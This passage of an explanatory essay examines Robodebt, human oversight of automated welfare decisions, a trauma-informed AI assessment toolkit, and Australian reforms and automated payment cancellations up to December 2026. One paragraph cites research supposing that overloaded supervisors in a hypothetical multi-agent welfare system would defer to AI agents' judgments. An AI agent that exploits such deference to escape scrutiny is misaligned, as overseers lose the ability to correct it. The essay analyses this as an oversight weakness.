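On the narrower reading, his view is also close to those of people who seem to disagree with him. The public administration scholar Moynihan gave *Robodebt* nearly the opposite subtitle, "When automation fails", yet he blames "the algorithm and policies" together. Carney favours what the legal scholar Jennifer Raso calls an infrastructural approach, which treats a decision as the joint product of tools, databases, workers, institutions and members of the public.

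### Oversight by people who want the result

Human oversight means that officials can check an automated result and stop or change it. How much it would have helped depends on which explanation of Robodebt is right. It works well against malfunctions such as the duplicated jobs. Income averaging was harder for an officer checking individual results to correct, because the officer would have needed payroll records that DHS no longer demanded.

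The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* warns that "a human in the loop" can be a deceptive safeguard, since the person reviewing the output may simply be signing it off. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, expect the same problem in a hypothetical welfare system run by many AI agents. They argue that the few remaining supervisors, under heavy workloads and pressure to cut costs, would tend to trust the agents' judgments, and that the supervisors' preference for efficiency would in turn shape how the agents behaved. DHS put its staff under similar pressure with much simpler software.

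Wilful ignorance needs a different remedy, because checking individual cases achieves little if nobody examines the results together. DHS corrected the debts it lost at the tribunal but continued the scheme. Someone has to be responsible for asking whether similar errors have a common cause and for reporting the answer to a person who can suspend the scheme.

Neither remedy works when the people in charge want the unlawful result. More reviewers inside the department would have answered to the same managers. Robodebt had human overseers at several levels. The DSS lawyers gave correct legal advice but had no power to stop the scheme. Cabinet could have stopped it, but the proposal it received did not mention averaging. The Ombudsman was independent, but he relied on DSS to tell him what its lawyers had been asked. An effective overseer would have needed independence from the departments, access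 to their documents without their cooperation, and the power to halt the scheme.

The Federal Court came closest to this. The government could not control whether Masterton and Amato sued, and it would have had to defend averaging before a judge. But Carney points out that the courts brought Robodebt down only on a point of law. He imagines a scheme that was lawful but otherwise identical, and another with similar political appeal that used machine learning or a large language model. He doubts that either would have ended without a change of government under the safeguards that existed before the Royal Commission.

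## What Henman proposes for AI in government, and how far reform has gone

Much of Henman's recent work aims to help social services find faults in AI systems before those faults harm clients. In February 2025, he and three colleagues argued for this in *AI is being used in social services* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2025), an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article begins with a child protection worker in Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. ChatGPT described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy", and the state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection. Henman and his colleagues worry that many harmful systems will never attract that sort of publicity.

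They describe four kinds of AI in social services. Chatbots offer mental health support or employment advice and help staff write reports. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew one called Tessa after advocates warned that it was giving harmful weight-loss advice. Recommender systems choose job ads, rental ads or educational material for each person. LinkedIn's system showed more job ads to men than to women, and social media feeds have shown pregnant women alarming videos about pregnancy. Recognition systems match faces or turn speech into text. A homeless shelter in Canada gave up facial recognition cameras over the risk to privacy, since it is hard to get informed consent from people who are mentally unwell or intoxicated. Risk-assessment systems predict outcomes such as child abuse, long-term unemployment or welfare fraud. An American tool for predicting child mistreatment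 unfairly targeted poor, black and biracial families and families with disabilities.

These examples show that such harms occur but not how common they are, and the LinkedIn and social media cases come from commercial platforms, not social services. The article does not mention Robodebt, which fits none of the four kinds neatly because it calculated debts by fixed rules. It is still relevant because it concerns harm to clients. Maitra and colleagues worry that AI can cause or renew trauma. Between 57 and 75 per cent of Australians experience at least one traumatic event, so many people who received a Robodebt letter had presumably already been through one.

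Henman advises evaluating a system before using it and continuing to evaluate it afterwards. Both seem necessary in light of Robodebt, because DHS failed to learn from either its pilots or the complaints of December 2016.

### How the toolkit works

Henman and his colleagues turned this advice into the Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit, or TIAKIT. They based it on the principles of trauma-informed care, case studies of harm from AI, and design workshops with service providers. The principles listed in the University of Queensland's *Trauma Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* (2026) include safety, transparency, collaboration with service users, real choice for them, and intersectionality, which here means considering how a person's several identities affect their experience of trauma and recovery.

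According to slides published by the Australian Evaluation Society, the first version of the toolkit had three parts: a short assessment of ten questions, a "domain-focused" assessment and a "technology-focused" one. Two of the questions are whether the organisation designed the system with its users and whether users can opt out of it. The answers are meant to help the organisation judge whether the risks outweigh the benefits. Henman, Fay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* that it can do this at any stage, from the first idea to a review of a running system.

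An opt-out is harder for a welfare agency to offer than for a counselling service, because people can decline to talk to a chatbot but a government cannot let them opt out of owing money. The nearest equivalent under Robodebt would have been a right to have an officer examine the file, the step that DHS had removed.

The organisation and its stakeholders answer the toolkit's questions themselves, although the research team has offered to lead pilot users through the process. The result is a service improvement plan. If the organisation finds that clients cannot opt out, it can include that in its plan, but the toolkit gives nobody outside the organisation the power to make it act or to suspend the service.

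The team was about to pilot an online version in February 2025 and was still looking for pilot organisations a year later. In 2026 it released a new version of the toolkit and a design game based on it. *Paper, pixels, and play*, a conference paper on the project, compares how the paper, digital and game formats affected participation and discussion. Its findings are evidence that the toolkit can get staff talking about AI, but not that it reduces harm to clients. Showing that would require comparing services that used the toolkit with similar ones that did not.

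According to the University of Queensland, Henman has also co-written submissions to a 2023 federal discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, a 2024 parliamentary inquiry into AI in the public sector, and the government's consultation on automated decision-making.

### What the government accepted

The Royal Commission wanted outside oversight as well as better design. In Recommendation 17.1, it said the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected by automated decisions would have a clear path to review, departments would explain on their websites how the process worked, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness, bias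 and ease of use.

The government accepted both in 2023. But Holmes had asked it only to "consider" these reforms, so it could accept them without promising a law or an auditor, and it promised neither in its *Government Response*. On disclosure, the government undertook to consider transparency about how automated processes operate, but left out Holmes's statement that business rules and algorithms should be available, the part closest to what Henman had proposed in 2017.

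Holmes also recommended attaching legal advice to budget proposals. The government accepted this only "in principle", arguing that ministers would find clear, short summaries more useful than full advices. But an official summary had misled Cabinet when it considered Robodebt in 2015. The government did agree that proposals should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, its own law office, had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. This requirement would make it riskier for officials to write a misleading summary.

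By November 2024 the government had completed some of the smaller reforms. According to its progress update, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (Australian Government, 2024), DSS had told its lawyers not to leave outside advice in draft indefinitely, as had happened with the 2018 advice. A new Administrative Review Tribunal had to publish decisions that involved significant conclusions of law. The update listed the audit body as "ongoing", along with a legal duty on public servants to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

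### What had become law by December 2026

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework for automated decisions from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary of the results in August 2025. Brookes, in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*, reported experts' complaints that the plan lacked groundwork and ambition. In July 2026, three years after Holmes reported, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes this as one of five AI safety priorities.

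In November 2025, without waiting for the framework, the health department made an automated tool compulsory for determining how much aged care funding a person should get. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when the tool gave less support to people whose health had declined. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman began an investigation. After the Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, the government made its own change. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says this change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

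A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would go further than anything in Robodebt by allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgment. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, called for the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to provide effective oversight and review. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, also warned that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review.

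On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill to put the Commission's two recommendations into law. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and offer a fast right of review, and the Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). A machine-written summary on the bill-tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), adds that agencies would have to assess the risks before automating and generally could not automate discretionary judgments, and that the Ombudsman could audit them. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards. OPAX had recorded no further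 progress by late November.

At the start of December 2026, Australia had neither the legal framework nor the audit body. A narrower rule was due to take effect on 10 December. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, explains that the rule requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Human review of the output does not exempt them. The rule would have covered a scheme like Robodebt, but a privacy policy statement would not have told people that DHS had averaged their income.

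The government also plans to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. Its first proposals concern large data centres and the training of the most advanced AI models, which have little to do with how an agency calculates a benefit.

### The return of automated welfare penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework offers the best evidence so far of how the post-Robodebt safeguards work. Under this largely automated system, unemployed people can have their payments suspended, reduced or cancelled if they miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia decides whether to reduce or cancel payments.

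Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of someone who persistently failed to meet these obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion and required them to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling. But nobody changed the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way. DEWR paused these cancellations in July 2024 but did not tell the Ombudsman about the problem until late November.

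Robodebt's managers pressed on despite warnings, whereas in DEWR's case Anderson found poor consultation, weak checking and a long delay before anyone acted. DEWR also stopped the decisions without a court case. That is an improvement, though a modest one for people who had lost the money they lived on.

Two parts of the system resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancel those of people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. Simon Duggan, who heads DEWR, had made the restart conditional on successful testing. The system had earlier cancelled 45 people's payments automatically under one of these powers, after officials had ordered a pause. The power behind the 964 unlawful cancellations is still on hold. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*,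 expected it to return in early 2027, with human involvement in key parts of the process.

Welfare and legal groups on DEWR's own reference group opposed the restart. They complained in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), that DEWR had not answered their questions about whether the system was lawful. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that the agencies illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. Anderson's figure of 964 is not comparable because it covers only cancellations under a single section of the law.

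### Would the reforms stop a repeat?

Carney tests the reforms by imagining a flawed automated scheme launched after Robodebt. He considers how people would find out that a computer was involved, how they could have its decision reviewed, whether one person's successful review would lead to changes for everyone, and whether the government would put things right once the flaw was public. He concludes that the reforms have restored adequate remedies for individuals but neglected harm to large groups and the causes of that harm. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), the text of the 2025 Carney Public Lecture, reaches much the same conclusion and argues that NDIS participants have even less protection.

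Events in 2026 mostly support this. On discovery, the federal information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies that were authorised to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so. Nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. For the New South Wales survey that Henman worked on, the state's Ombudsman hired outside researchers by tender to look for the systems, instead of relying on each agency to publish a list.

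Individual review is stronger than it was in 2017, because other recipients and their lawyers could now read and rely on a ruling against a practice like income averaging. But somebody still has to appeal, and a published ruling does not by itself make an agency stop the practice. Review was also weak in aged care, where hundreds of people asked for reviews before assessors had any power to overrule the tool.

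DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, more than two years after the pause. It is using its own records to find those most likely to be eligible, which is better than waiting for them to come forward, but they still have to apply.

### When an agency does not want to find the problem

A weakness of self-assessment is that the organisation judges its own work, and even an honest assessment can miss a fault. Anderson found that quality checks at both DEWR and Services Australia had failed to pick up the unlawful cancellations. Questions about co-design and opting out might also have missed them, because the program had not been updated to match the amended law, and finding that error required comparing the two.

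An agency that wants the result is harder to restrain, given the culture that Henman blames for Robodebt. DHS went ahead despite its own analysis and the objections of DSS's lawyers, so having to complete another form would probably not have stopped it. Carney also doubts this kind of safeguard, arguing that preventive measures at the design stage are problematic where a government makes decisions about people en masse.

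A written assessment could still be useful to others. If a named official had had to record whether anyone had tested averaging or consulted recipients, Holmes would have had a much easier start, and officials would have found it harder to claim ignorance. That only works if the assessment is compulsory and an outsider can demand to see it. Chaney's bill would provide for both, so a toolkit like Henman's could work well under it. The voluntary version may be enough for social service organisations that want to treat their clients well.

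Agencies do not always do what the law requires, however. The 2022 Act that gave officials the discretion over cancellations also required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for using technology in employment services. Anderson found in August 2025 that the head of DEWR had not done so. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when it resumed the penalties.
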